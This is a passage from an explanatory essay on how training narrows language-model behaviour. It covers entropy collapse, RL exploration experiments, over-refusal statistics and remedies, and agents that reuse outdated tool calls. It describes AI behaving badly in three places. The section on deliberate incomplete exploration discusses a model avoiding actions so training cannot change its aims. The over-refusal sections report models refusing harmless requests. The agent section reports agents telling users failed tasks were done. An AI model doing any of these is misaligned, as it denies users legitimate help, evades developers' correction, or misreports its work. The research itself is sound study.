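But a fall in entropy can be harmless, since a model that has learned the right answer should be more certain of it. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods and finds that entropy is an unreliable guide to accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of the problems on a standard mathematics test, depending on their size. Some methods that preserved more entropy did no better. So the formula may describe how accuracy and entropy usually change together in ordinary training, without showing that keeping entropy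 high would raise the highest accuracy a model can reach.

### Solutions the model can finish but no longer starts

Researchers can use a number puzzle called Countdown to check which solutions a model stops finding during training, because a computer can list them all. The player has to reach a target using each given number once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and another is (9 − 5) × 7 − 4.

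Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on such puzzles. Between steps 50 and 275, its chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of all valid solutions it found in 320 attempts per puzzle fell from 34% to 11%. A second model, trained with GRPO, showed the same pattern. The narrowing also appeared on puzzles the model could solve both early and late in training, so it didn't happen only because the model had forgotten how to solve harder ones.

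The researchers then wrote the start of a solution for the trained model, such as "4 ×", and let it continue. For openings the model rarely chose, this raised the share of attempts that ended in a valid solution with that opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same help, the step-50 model reached 11.3%. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions, even though it had become less likely to start them.

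This is close to the forced-evidence test, except that the model did not then train on the results. It is good evidence against a general loss of ability. Zhou and Li suggest that the model learns to sample an opening less often if it does worse than average early in training. This is another form of the hot stove effect.

Asking the model to use a different method did not bring back the missing solutions. Mixing some of its later layers with their weights from step 50 increased the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing first-attempt accuracy.

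In Countdown, all valid solutions are equally good, so dropping all but one does no harm and is not lock-in. It would matter if the rules changed. For example, if multiplication were penalized, a model that now rarely started with subtraction would have little experience of such solutions to learn from, even if it could finish them well.

### Does the training find new solutions?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything they could not already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original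 model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

In a hypothetical example, allowing more attempts changes which of two models scores higher. A model that always solves 60 problems out of 100 and never solves the others scores 60% however many attempts it gets. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt scores 2% with one attempt but about 99% with 256.

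With so many attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved in one test. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The original models also caught up in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

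Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that training on a stronger model's solutions could widen that range. We would expect both findings from the two-action example, since supplied solutions can include steps that the model almost never takes.

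In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) also found, by looking at individual tokens, that reinforcement learning mostly redistributes probability among options the original model already considered plausible. In two trained versions of a 32-billion-weight model, the probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% and more than 98% of positions. On average, the changes were largest near the start of an answer, as in Countdown. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote an answer, it recovered the trained model's gains. Training on supplied examples changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

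Some researchers replied that the training had been too short or had included too few attempts. The ProRL method continued reinforcement learning for thousands of steps, and its developers reported progress on puzzles that the original model did poorly on. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and increased the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. An action with a probability of 0.1% has about a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, and about a 40% chance in 512.

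With 16 attempts, another 134 hours of training raised the model's mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0. With 512 attempts, the score reached 62.9 after 123 hours and 63.0 after 174. The programming score rose from 52.0 to 52.7 with 16 attempts, and to 54.2 after the longer run with 512. These small gains suggest that the plateau came partly from seeing too few alternatives. They are gains in first-attempt accuracy, so they don't show that the model learned to solve problems that had been out of reach. On some tests neither method brought consistent gains, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 attempts may be too few for the hardest problems.

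*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that a model can learn something new. The researchers wrote puzzles based on an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured marks on their tapes. The model had to write the factory as a program in a language they had invented, so it could not have seen solutions before. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

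The model did not improve under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only programs that passed every test. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and levelled off while still writing almost no complete solutions. Starting from that model, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test, but then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

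The model did this without a teacher's solutions. Partial credit let it learn from differences between programs that all failed, so it could move towards a complete solution before it had written one. Partial credit works well in programming, where a computer can run many small tests on each program, but is harder to use when only the final answer shows whether an attempt was any good.

*SAGE* (2026) includes a theorem that standard reinforcement learning of this kind cannot give a noticeable probability to correct answers that were practically absent from the original model. Sun's result need not contradict the theorem, because the partial-credit stage may have produced a new starting model for which complete solutions were rare but no longer practically absent. The ordinary method's failure on the same puzzles supports Yue's view of that method, but the staged training shows that reinforcement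 learning as a whole is less limited.

Eight failed attempts at a problem are weak evidence that a model will keep failing it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracks 3,795 problems that a model failed in all of its first eight attempts. The model eventually solved about 65% of them during training. With a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail eight times in a row 92% of the time, so it may have had a small chance of solving many of these problems from the start. Practice on other problems probably helped too.

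### Penalising wrong answers

Training can reward right answers, penalise wrong ones, or do both. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a mathematics model with 7 billion weights only by rewarding its correct answers, and another only by penalising its wrong ones.

On a standard test, the original model solved 63.2% of problems at the first attempt and 96.9% within 256 attempts. Training that only rewarded right answers raised the first figure to 74.1% but lowered the second to 91.2%. Training that only penalised wrong answers raised the first figure to 75.7% and left the second at 96.9%.

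Rewarding an answer the model has just written makes every other answer less likely, including other correct ones. Penalising a wrong answer moves probability to the alternatives, and the more likely ones gain most. If the model gives the wrong answer half the time, a second answer 30% of the time and a third 1% of the time, the penalty pushes the second up 30 times as strongly as the third. Penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, whereas rewards can keep making it more certain of an answer it already gets right.

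Penalties are therefore better at preserving plausible alternatives than at reviving very rare ones. In the geometry example, penalising coordinates by 1 point and giving nothing for adding a line would produce the same average push as rewarding the line, η × p(1 − p). The push would come in tiny amounts at almost every attempt instead of in rare large ones, so the model would not have to wait for a lucky success, but the probability of adding a line would rise no faster on average. With GRPO, there would be no push at all when every attempt in a group fails, because equal penalties cancel out just as equal zeros do.

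Zhu and colleagues also tried combining rewards and penalties, with the rewards a tenth as strong. The combination solved 76.6% of problems on the first attempt and 96.7% within 256. On a harder competition test, it solved 56.7% within 256 attempts, compared with 46.7% for the original model, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

### Getting rare actions into the training data

A common remedy in other kinds of reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability across more actions. Cui and colleagues tried several strengths. The weaker ones had little effect, and the strongest made entropy rise uncontrollably. An intermediate strength kept entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than the alternatives.

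Another remedy is to loosen clipping, the limit that PPO and related methods place on how far one batch of answers can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, training stops pushing up a rewarded token once its probability has risen by a fifth, so a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 0.1% only to 0.12%. Raising the upper limit to 28% gives rare tokens slightly more room to rise. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the upper limit tends to make a model more certain and the lower limit tends to make it less certain, even when the rewards are random.

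Cui and colleagues compared this looser limit with two methods of their own, which restrict learning from the small fraction of tokens that reduce entropy most. Clip-Cov ignores some of those tokens, while KL-Cov penalises large changes to their probabilities. A model with 7 billion weights averaged 38.6 on seven mathematics tests with ordinary GRPO, 38.8 with the looser limit, 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov. For a model with 32 billion weights, the averages were 45.8, 47.2, 50.3 and 52.2, in the same order.

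The gains may depend on the details of training. In the comparison in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov had the best average for a model with 3 billion weights. But when it was used on a model with 7 billion, accuracy on one test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The larger model's answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost all of them failed. Most updates then contained no difference in scores to learn from, so the model never recovered.

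Bonuses and looser limits change how likely a rare action is, but the model still has to produce the action before it can learn from it, as *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) points out. If a remedy raises an action's probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, a batch of 64 attempts will still contain no examples of it 88% of the time.

Trainers can instead ensure that unusual attempts occur. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) proposes dividing the attempts at each problem equally among several plausible first tokens, because an unlikely first token doesn't necessarily lead to a worse answer. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) has another model write the start of a solution and trains the main model to finish it. Both methods resemble the Countdown experiment, except that the model also learns from what happens next. Trainers don't need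 to know the whole solution if they supply only the opening.

Cai and colleagues added a small number of complete solutions to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every problem 256 times to find the limit of what it could solve. They then had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems near that limit, trained the model on these, and resumed reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this method raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

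Cai and colleagues also chose the practice problems differently from ordinary training, so the teacher's solutions may not fully explain the result. Still, the result fits the two-action example, in which a few supplied successes can make a rare action likely enough for the model to find further successes by itself.

### Avoiding an experience on purpose

In all these experiments, the model neglects an action simply because it is unlikely to choose it. A more capable system might neglect an action deliberately, because it foresees how learning from it would change its aims. Steven Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls something similar "exploration hacking".

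Byrnes's argument depends on a difference between learning facts and acquiring desires. Someone can learn from a book that cigarettes are addictive, but the desire for them comes from smoking. The brain-like AI that Byrnes imagines learns facts and acquires desires through separate processes, so it could predict that an experience it has never had would change its desires. It would need to understand itself and its training well enough to make that prediction, and be able to avoid the experience.

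Avoiding an action so that it is never rewarded could protect good aims as well as bad ones. Suppose an assistant that cares about honesty realises that users would reward a flattering lie, and that the reward would make it more inclined to lie. It can stay honest by never telling the lie. Another assistant might already like to flatter people when its developers start rewarding frank criticism. If it is never frank, the developers have no frankness to reward, and it goes on flattering. Byrnes notes that either choice is good by the system's own standards, and only the developers would call one good and the other bad.

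Some alignment researchers hope that a system with good aims would protect those aims from later training that might corrupt them. Others worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system with bad aims behaves well during training so that the training will not change it. In some experiments, language models have acted during training in ways that protected their existing behaviour from change.

Developers could not easily tell from a model's answers alone whether it is flattering deliberately or is merely unlikely to be frank. Telling the model that frank answers now score well might help, since only a deliberate flatterer would treat that as a reason to avoid frankness.

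The developers could also train the flatterer on frank answers written by someone else. It controls what it writes but not what its developers put in the training data, so these examples would get around this kind of avoidance. Byrnes also considers a system that protects its desires more directly, by hacking into itself and changing its own learning rates. Supplying the missing examples might not be enough against such a system, though Byrnes adds that a system might want to prevent a change in its desires and be unable to.

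## Language models that refuse harmless requests

Some language models refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, some refuse to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) because the question resembles a request for help with killing something alive.

The model's avoidance has spread too widely, like that of the players who were stung by a striped bee with six legs and then avoided every bee with six legs. This is not strictly lock-in, because the question about Python was harmless all along. But a model that refuses such questions gets no evidence about them, just as the players got none about the hives they avoided.

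### How refusal spreads

Developers teach models to refuse partly by fine-tuning them on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 1,000 such pairs and 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, but their refusal rate for harmless requests that resembled harmful ones also rose above 20%. During part of the training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms.

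Refusal spreads because the model uses the same weights for every request. A training step that makes it more likely to refuse one request also affects any request that the network treats as similar:

change for the look-alike ≈ similarity × change for the harmful request

In an invented example, a model's preference for refusing starts at −4 for both a harmful request and its harmless look-alike, a 2% chance of refusal on the logit scale used for the geometry problems. Training raises the preference by 8 for the harmful request, to +4, or a 98% chance. If the similarity between the two requests is 0.6, the preference for refusing the look-alike rises by 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, to 0.8, and the model refuses it 69% of the time. If the similarity is 0.2, the model refuses it only 8% of the time. Lu and colleagues found that the similarity between harmful requests and their look-alikes stayed high and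 about the same throughout ordinary fine-tuning.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, add that refusals are worded much alike. Training steps from different harmful requests therefore push the weights in nearly the same direction and add up, while steps from helpful answers are more scattered. In one model, they also found that the internal representations of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes were distinct at the 13th of 32 layers but overlapped more in later ones. The model may have detected the difference and then lost it before answering. However, the evidence comes from plots that reduce the data to a few dimensions, which can make separate groups appear to overlap.

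A model that relies on surface features can refuse harmless requests and also carry out harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a message whose writer is proud to be Jewish. Llama-3-8B refused to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested AI agents with documents that a legal hold barred them from sending out. One model held back in all seven tasks when the document carried an explicit warning, but in none when the document stated the same restriction as plain facts. Two other models showed smaller differences that could be due to chance, and the pattern did not appear consistently in a second set of tasks.

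### Why a released model does not correct itself

Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it, so random exploration, which let the simulated learner recover, would not help a released model. Even if the model happened to answer the question about Python and the user was delighted, its weights would stay the same.

The user can still explain what they meant, and the model may then answer. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's models, says that Claude models have traditionally let users talk them out of mistaken refusals. But without some form of memory, the model starts the next conversation with the same habit.

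So the developers have to make the correction. They have an advantage over the girl with the dogs, because they can usually tell that a question about Python is harmless by reading it, without seeing what would have happened if the model had answered. They have to test the model on harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a safety test made up only of harmful ones. Some questions are hard to judge from the text, since a doctor and a poisoner might ask about the same toxin in the same words.

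### How often models refuse harmless requests

XSTest, a 2023 benchmark, includes 250 harmless requests that people wrote to sound dangerous. OR-Bench followed in 2024. Lu and colleagues used 1,319 of OR-Bench's requests, which one language model generated and several others checked.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models with publicly available weights, many of them from before 2026. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. A small DeepSeek model refused the fewest, but it also complied with 29.71% of harmful requests. Airavata, an Indian model, refused the most and still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.80% of harmless requests and complying with 0.16% of harmful ones.

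Across the 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). With so few models, a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible, and Xiao notes that the earlier OR-Bench study found the two strongly linked. Even so, a model can refuse many harmless requests and still be unsafe, or refuse few and be safe.

More recent commercial models refuse very few harmless requests in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report published with the model, covers requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless ones without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation), and 0.34% on the Claude.ai website, where it has such a prompt. Of the five 2026 models compared, Claude Sonnet 5 refused the most, at 0.59% without a system prompt and 1.54% on Claude.ai.

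Anthropic's earlier models refused 0.13% (Opus 4.1), 0.05% (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.23% (Opus 4.5) of harmless requests. Apart from Sonnet 5's rate on the website, all these rates are below 1%. They haven't fallen steadily, although Anthropic has changed its tests in the meantime. They aren't comparable with the rates from XSTest and OR-Bench, whose creators chose requests likely to provoke a mistaken refusal.

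A product may refuse many requests even if its underlying model almost never refuses harmless ones, because separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to the released model. Without classifiers, Claude Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside tests of the model, reports that with classifiers, the testing company Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the system handed about 8% of the test tasks to a weaker model.

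### Is this learned helplessness?

In experiments by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier in the 1960s, dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape from shocks even when they could. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) proposes "learned incapacity" as a similar term for models that can do a task but say they can't.

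Lee held one 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial model, then sorted the turns into normal answers, refusals and remarks by the model about its own role. The model gave a detailed analysis of the Korean market for AI hiring software but would not judge its own provider, citing a lack of access to internal documents. When Lee pointed out the contrast, the model agreed that it was "an obvious inconsistency". Roughly the first 30 turns were mostly normal answers, and refusals and remarks about the model's role became more common later.

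The model refused selectively in the conversation, but this does not show that refusals built up over time, because the questions also shifted from business to the provider. Lee chose the material because it contained such refusals, and pressed the model hard. Some turns labelled as refusals look like ordinary disagreement. In one, Lee claimed to have worked out how to manipulate the inside of a language model, and the model replied that this was not true.

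Lee also fitted a mathematical model to the labels, with smoothing set so that the average probability of a self-descriptive remark was about 0.5 in turns that contained one. Lee then took values near 0.5 as a sign that the model was in transition. This reasoning is circular, and Lee acknowledges that the choice of smoothing was interpretive.

Lee offers the comparison with helplessness as a descriptive analogy, not a claim about causes. The helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference, whereas a model in safety training learns that refusing avoids a penalty. The model is more like Solomon's dogs, which jumped because jumping had worked. If every response to a question received the same penalty, a method such as GRPO would teach the model nothing. A proper test would compare a model whose penalties depend on its responses with one that receives the same number of penalties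 regardless of what it does.

### Training on harmless look-alikes

Researchers can confront a model that refuses too much with the evidence by training it on harmless look-alikes of harmful requests, paired with helpful answers. Chen and colleagues did this with three older safety-trained models, using 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with answers and 100 look-alikes with answers. They trained on the set five times, for about 625 updates. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, which removes the part of each look-alike's training step that lies along the refusals' common direction. Their method also pushes apart the network's internal representations of harmful requests and look-alikes.

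The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model failed to answer on a hard version of OR-Bench.

| Model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 74% | 34% | 23% |
| Llama-2-13B | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| Gemma-7B | 38% | 42% | 30% |

The Llama models also improved on tests that were not a source of training examples. On one of these tests, ordinary fine-tuning cut Llama-2-7B's mistaken refusals from 24% to 8%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the 100 look-alikes from the effect of the 200 ordinary requests, which may also have made the models more willing to answer.

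The models mostly remained safe after training. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B scored 96% before training and after either kind. On another, its share of unsafe responses rose from 0.2% to 2.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 1.4% with the new method. Llama-2-13B did not get worse on either set, and Gemma-7B improved on both.

Lu and colleagues had less success when they simply added look-alikes from XSTest to the training set while their models were first learning to refuse. On OR-Bench, the share of requests answered rose from 34% to 53% for one model, stayed at 59% for another and fell from 72% to 69% for the third. One likely reason is that look-alikes made up about 1% of their training set, compared with a fifth of Chen's.

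In the invented example, the similarity between the harmless look-alike and the harmful request also matters. Suppose trainers teach the model to answer the look-alike until its chance of refusing drops from 69% to 5%. With a similarity of 0.6, its chance of refusing the harmful request also drops, from 98% to 85%. Training on both kinds of request together can reach 5% for the look-alike and 98% for the harmful request, but it takes about twice as much total training as it would with a similarity of 0.2.

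Lu and colleagues therefore first trained the models to tell 500 harmful requests from 250 harmless look-alikes, and only then taught them to refuse. After this training, the three models answered 71% to 85% of the OR-Bench requests. Their safety scores were within two percentage points of those from ordinary training, or better. They scored slightly lower on some tests of general knowledge, and for the two larger models, a judge preferred the ordinary version's answers slightly more often.

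*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes another approach, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model both for helpful answers to harmless requests and for not refusing them. The judge's instructions distinguish five degrees of refusal, from a direct answer to a scolding that ends the conversation. Such a scale could help a model that hardly ever gives a full answer, because training could reward a partial answer more than a flat refusal.

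### How firmly the habit holds

Training on 500 examples removed more than half of Llama-2's mistaken refusals on the hard test, so the model could clearly still learn. A lack of evidence that the requests were harmless better explains why it had kept refusing them. Without further training, it would have continued to do so indefinitely in use.

Some of the refusal habit remained after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples made Gemma-7B slightly worse on the hard test, though it improved on several others. Chen's method still left all three models refusing between 23% and 30% of the hard requests. If the harmful examples outweigh the harmless look-alikes in each round of training, more data in the same proportions may not help much.

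Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal habits are also fairly stable within families of models. Llama-2-7B refused 6.6% of harmless requests on one test, and the later Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6%. Because developers train each generation largely afresh, this similarity more likely reflects a company's data and policies than a habit that survived retraining. The study included only a few generations of each family, so the differences between families could be due to chance.

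Other researchers have reported that fine-tuned models can drift back towards what they learned in pretraining when training continues on new data. This drift would not explain lasting over-refusal. Models learn most of their refusals after pretraining, so drifting back should weaken mistaken and justified refusals alike. It would be a reason to doubt that any correction lasts, including one that made the model safer. Lu's result is mildly reassuring here, because the separation between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes still helped after a later round of training on refusals.

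Instructions can also change the balance between avoiding harmful responses and refusing harmless requests, without any training. Fable 5.1's system prompt raised its rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, while its rate of mistaken refusals rose only from 0% to 0.34%.

### When mistaken refusals are worth it

Some over-refusal may be justified for safety, just as the girl may be right to cross the road when a bite would be very serious. Anthropic made this argument in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It had launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. The blocked questions went to a less capable model, so users still got an answer. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

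Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. The number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The correction was quick, but the classifier is a separate filter that the company had deliberately made too broad, so this is weak evidence about how hard it is to change a habit in the model itself.

Suppose one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous. A classifier that blocks 95% of the harmless ones stops about 9,500 of them for each dangerous question it catches. A second classifier that blocks 85% fewer harmless questions stops about 1,400. If stopping the dangerous question is worth 5,000 lost answers, only the second classifier is worth using. If it is worth a million, both are worth using, but the second is still better as long as it catches the same dangerous questions. High stakes can therefore justify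 a broad filter, but only until a more precise one exists.

Refusing more does not necessarily make a model safer, though the argument also assumes it does. Airavata refused two harmless requests in five and still complied with many harmful ones, so most of its refusals brought no safety benefit. General instructions to be careful can also cause needless failures. Xiao gave agents 51 legitimate tasks in which an unreliable source contained a false warning. Telling the agents to put caution first raised the share of tasks they failed because of the warning from 10% to 86% for one model, 22% to 65% for another and 27% to 41% for a third.

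Xiao then told the agents to check a warning against official records before giving up. On a smaller set of 15 tasks, completion rose from 13% to 100% for the first model, from 27% to 100% for the second and from 33% to 73% for the third. These agents could find out whether the danger was real without taking the risk. A model answering a biology question has no such record of what the person asking intends to do. Anthropic now checks the person instead, through a programme that gives life scientists access to models with looser biology safeguards.

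## Language-model agents that rely on outdated experience

A released language model keeps the same weights, but it can still learn from its prompt, the text it reads before each reply. If a command fails early in a conversation, the record of the failure stays in the prompt, and the model can choose a different command next time. AI agents are language models that act through software tools. Developers let these agents save notes and read them in later sessions, so that this learning carries beyond one conversation.

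Because an agent's weights stay fixed, experience can't reduce its ability to learn the way long training can reduce a network's. If an agent relies on outdated experience, it probably either hasn't encountered evidence of a change or hasn't used it.

### Giving up on the best option

The simplest tests present language models with the same choice that the simulated learner faced. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had language models choose repeatedly among five buttons. The best button gave a point 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. The prompt listed every earlier press and its result, but not what the other buttons would have given.

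With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 rounds each. In more than 60% of them, it pressed the best button a few times and then never pressed it again.

A greedy learner can also abandon the best button after a single piece of bad luck. Suppose it presses each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average. Two times in five, the best button pays nothing on its first press, so its average is 0. If any other button pays on its first press, that button's average can fall close to 0 but never reach it, so the learner never returns to the best one. This alone happens in about 35% of games. But in shorter games with the same prompt, GPT-4 pressed the button with the highest average in only about half of the rounds, so it was not simply greedy, and bad luck does not fully explain why it neglected the best button.

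Across three models and dozens of prompt settings, only GPT-4 with one particular prompt worked. The prompt hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and gave the number of presses and the average result for each button instead of the full list of results. In 40 games of 200 rounds, this version never pressed the best button during the second half in 3% of games. With the full list, the figure was 12%. The list contained the same evidence, so part of GPT-4's trouble was in using what it had already seen.

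A model can also reason correctly and then fail to act on its conclusion. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, on a similar task that called for an exploration bonus. The model's written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but it still took the greedy option in 58% of those cases. Two smaller versions made better choices after reinforcement learning on their own reasoning.

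Newer models still get stuck when they choose between tools. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools for scheduling meetings. Only one group worked at a time, and a call to any other returned a failure message with no further detail. The group that worked could change without notice every 15 to 25 turns.

Most of the models had the most trouble when the new working group had never worked before, so any earlier call to it had failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite left the working group out of 17% of its turns after a switch back to a group that had worked at the start, and out of 57% after a switch to a group that had never worked. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 0% and 13%. This looks like the hot stove effect, although an agent that had never tried the group would show the same pattern.

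Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped leaving out groups that had just begun to work, which they had previously done in 18% and 36% of turns respectively. The instruction barely helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and made Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 slightly worse. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, but the starting figure is misleadingly low because the score penalises an agent for calling other tools alongside the working one. GPT-5.5 often did this while still completing most of its tasks.

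### Repeating a call that used to work

An agent can also go wrong by repeating something that worked before. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave agents small calendar, task-list and mail services, then changed one detail of a service without telling the agents. In one case, an agent had scheduled a meeting by listing the participants in a field called "attendees". After the service renamed the field "guests", the agent still used "attendees" in its next call. The service accepted the call but ignored the unknown field, so the agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting, although the calendar showed a meeting with no participants.

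This change is silent, meaning that the agent gets no error message when it does what it did before. The agent was repeating something that had gone well, and nothing bad had happened to it, so this is not a case of avoidance. Like the dogs that kept jumping, the agent lacks evidence of the change, but no pain or fear is involved.

Xu and colleagues ran 12,624 episodes with six models. Some agents gained experience by completing one task themselves, then did a final task on either the same version of the service or a changed one. Other agents did only the final task. Every agent could search the current documentation and look up what the service had stored.

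Some changes renamed a field or a value, or replaced one field with another. Others changed what a number meant, so that priority 1 might go from highest to lowest. Real software is also inconsistent about such details. For example, priority 1 is the highest priority in some interfaces for the to-do app Todoist and the lowest in others.

The table gives the share of final tasks that agents completed correctly.

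| Where an agent could learn of the change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| New field or value, in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| New field or value, also in the tool's own definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| New meaning of a number, in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| New meaning of a number, not in the documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |

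In the last row, the documentation gave only the range of a number, such as 1 to 4. Agents without experience had to guess what the numbers meant. They always got the month right if January was month 1, but only 40% of the time if it was month 0. Agents with experience had seen an explanation of the numbers in their first task.

Whether experience helps on average depends on how often tools change. With incomplete documentation, an agent that relies on experience succeeds 100% of the time if the tool is the same and 23% if it has changed. Its average success rate is higher than the 63% of an agent without experience unless the chance of a change is above about 48%. With complete documentation, agents without experience do nearly as well as those with valid experience, so experience mainly saves some calls.

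The experienced agents failed because they stopped checking the documentation. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience always searched it before their first call that changed stored data. Among agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, at most 6% did so in any condition. One agent noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." When the documentation was complete, agents reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

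Agents with more experience succeeded less often after a change. With complete documentation, they succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Storing the experience outside the conversation reduced the harm but did not remove it. In tasks that depended on an earlier one, agents succeeded after a change 47% of the time if the earlier task was still in the conversation, 72% if they had written a memory file about it and 61% if they had saved a reusable script with a note. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, perhaps because a short summary gave them less to copy.

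The services were small, and each differed in only one detail. Three of the six models were "Flash" versions built for speed, so stronger models may check more often.

### Getting agents to check

Announcing the change, with a new version number in the tool descriptions and a notice of the update in the final task, raised success only from 46% to 50%.

The effect of telling agents to read the documentation before writing depended on where the instruction appeared. In the system prompt, it lowered success to 29%. Agents followed it 98% of the time in the earlier task, but only 4% of the time in the final task, when they had a previous success to copy. When Xu and colleagues put the same instruction in the final request, every agent searched the documentation and success rose to 99%. Success reached only 25% when the documentation was incomplete, because the answer was missing.

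Reading the documentation when nothing has changed takes about 0.6 extra calls per task. If a failed task does as much harm as 100 wasted calls, reading is worthwhile when the chance of a change is above about 1.2%, assuming the documentation is complete.

The most reliable remedy Xu and colleagues found was to tell agents to read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch before finishing. Success rose to 91% with complete documentation and 69% without it. The agents still made the old call first, then saw the error and fixed it. This forced-evidence test shows that they could learn from the evidence once they had it. They made 6.5 calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 without it, compared with about three for an agent with valid experience.

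Agents did not always use evidence they hadn't requested. When every write returned the stored result automatically, success rose from 45% to 79%. But in 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the agent received a result that showed the mistake and did nothing about it.

Agents also copy good habits. In another condition, the researchers wrote the earlier task and included a step that read back the result. Agents then read back their own result in 84% of runs, compared with 30% after a task they had done themselves, and succeeded in 88%. A habit is therefore much less dangerous if it includes checking, so experiments with neatly written histories can underestimate the problem.

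### When the old call visibly goes wrong

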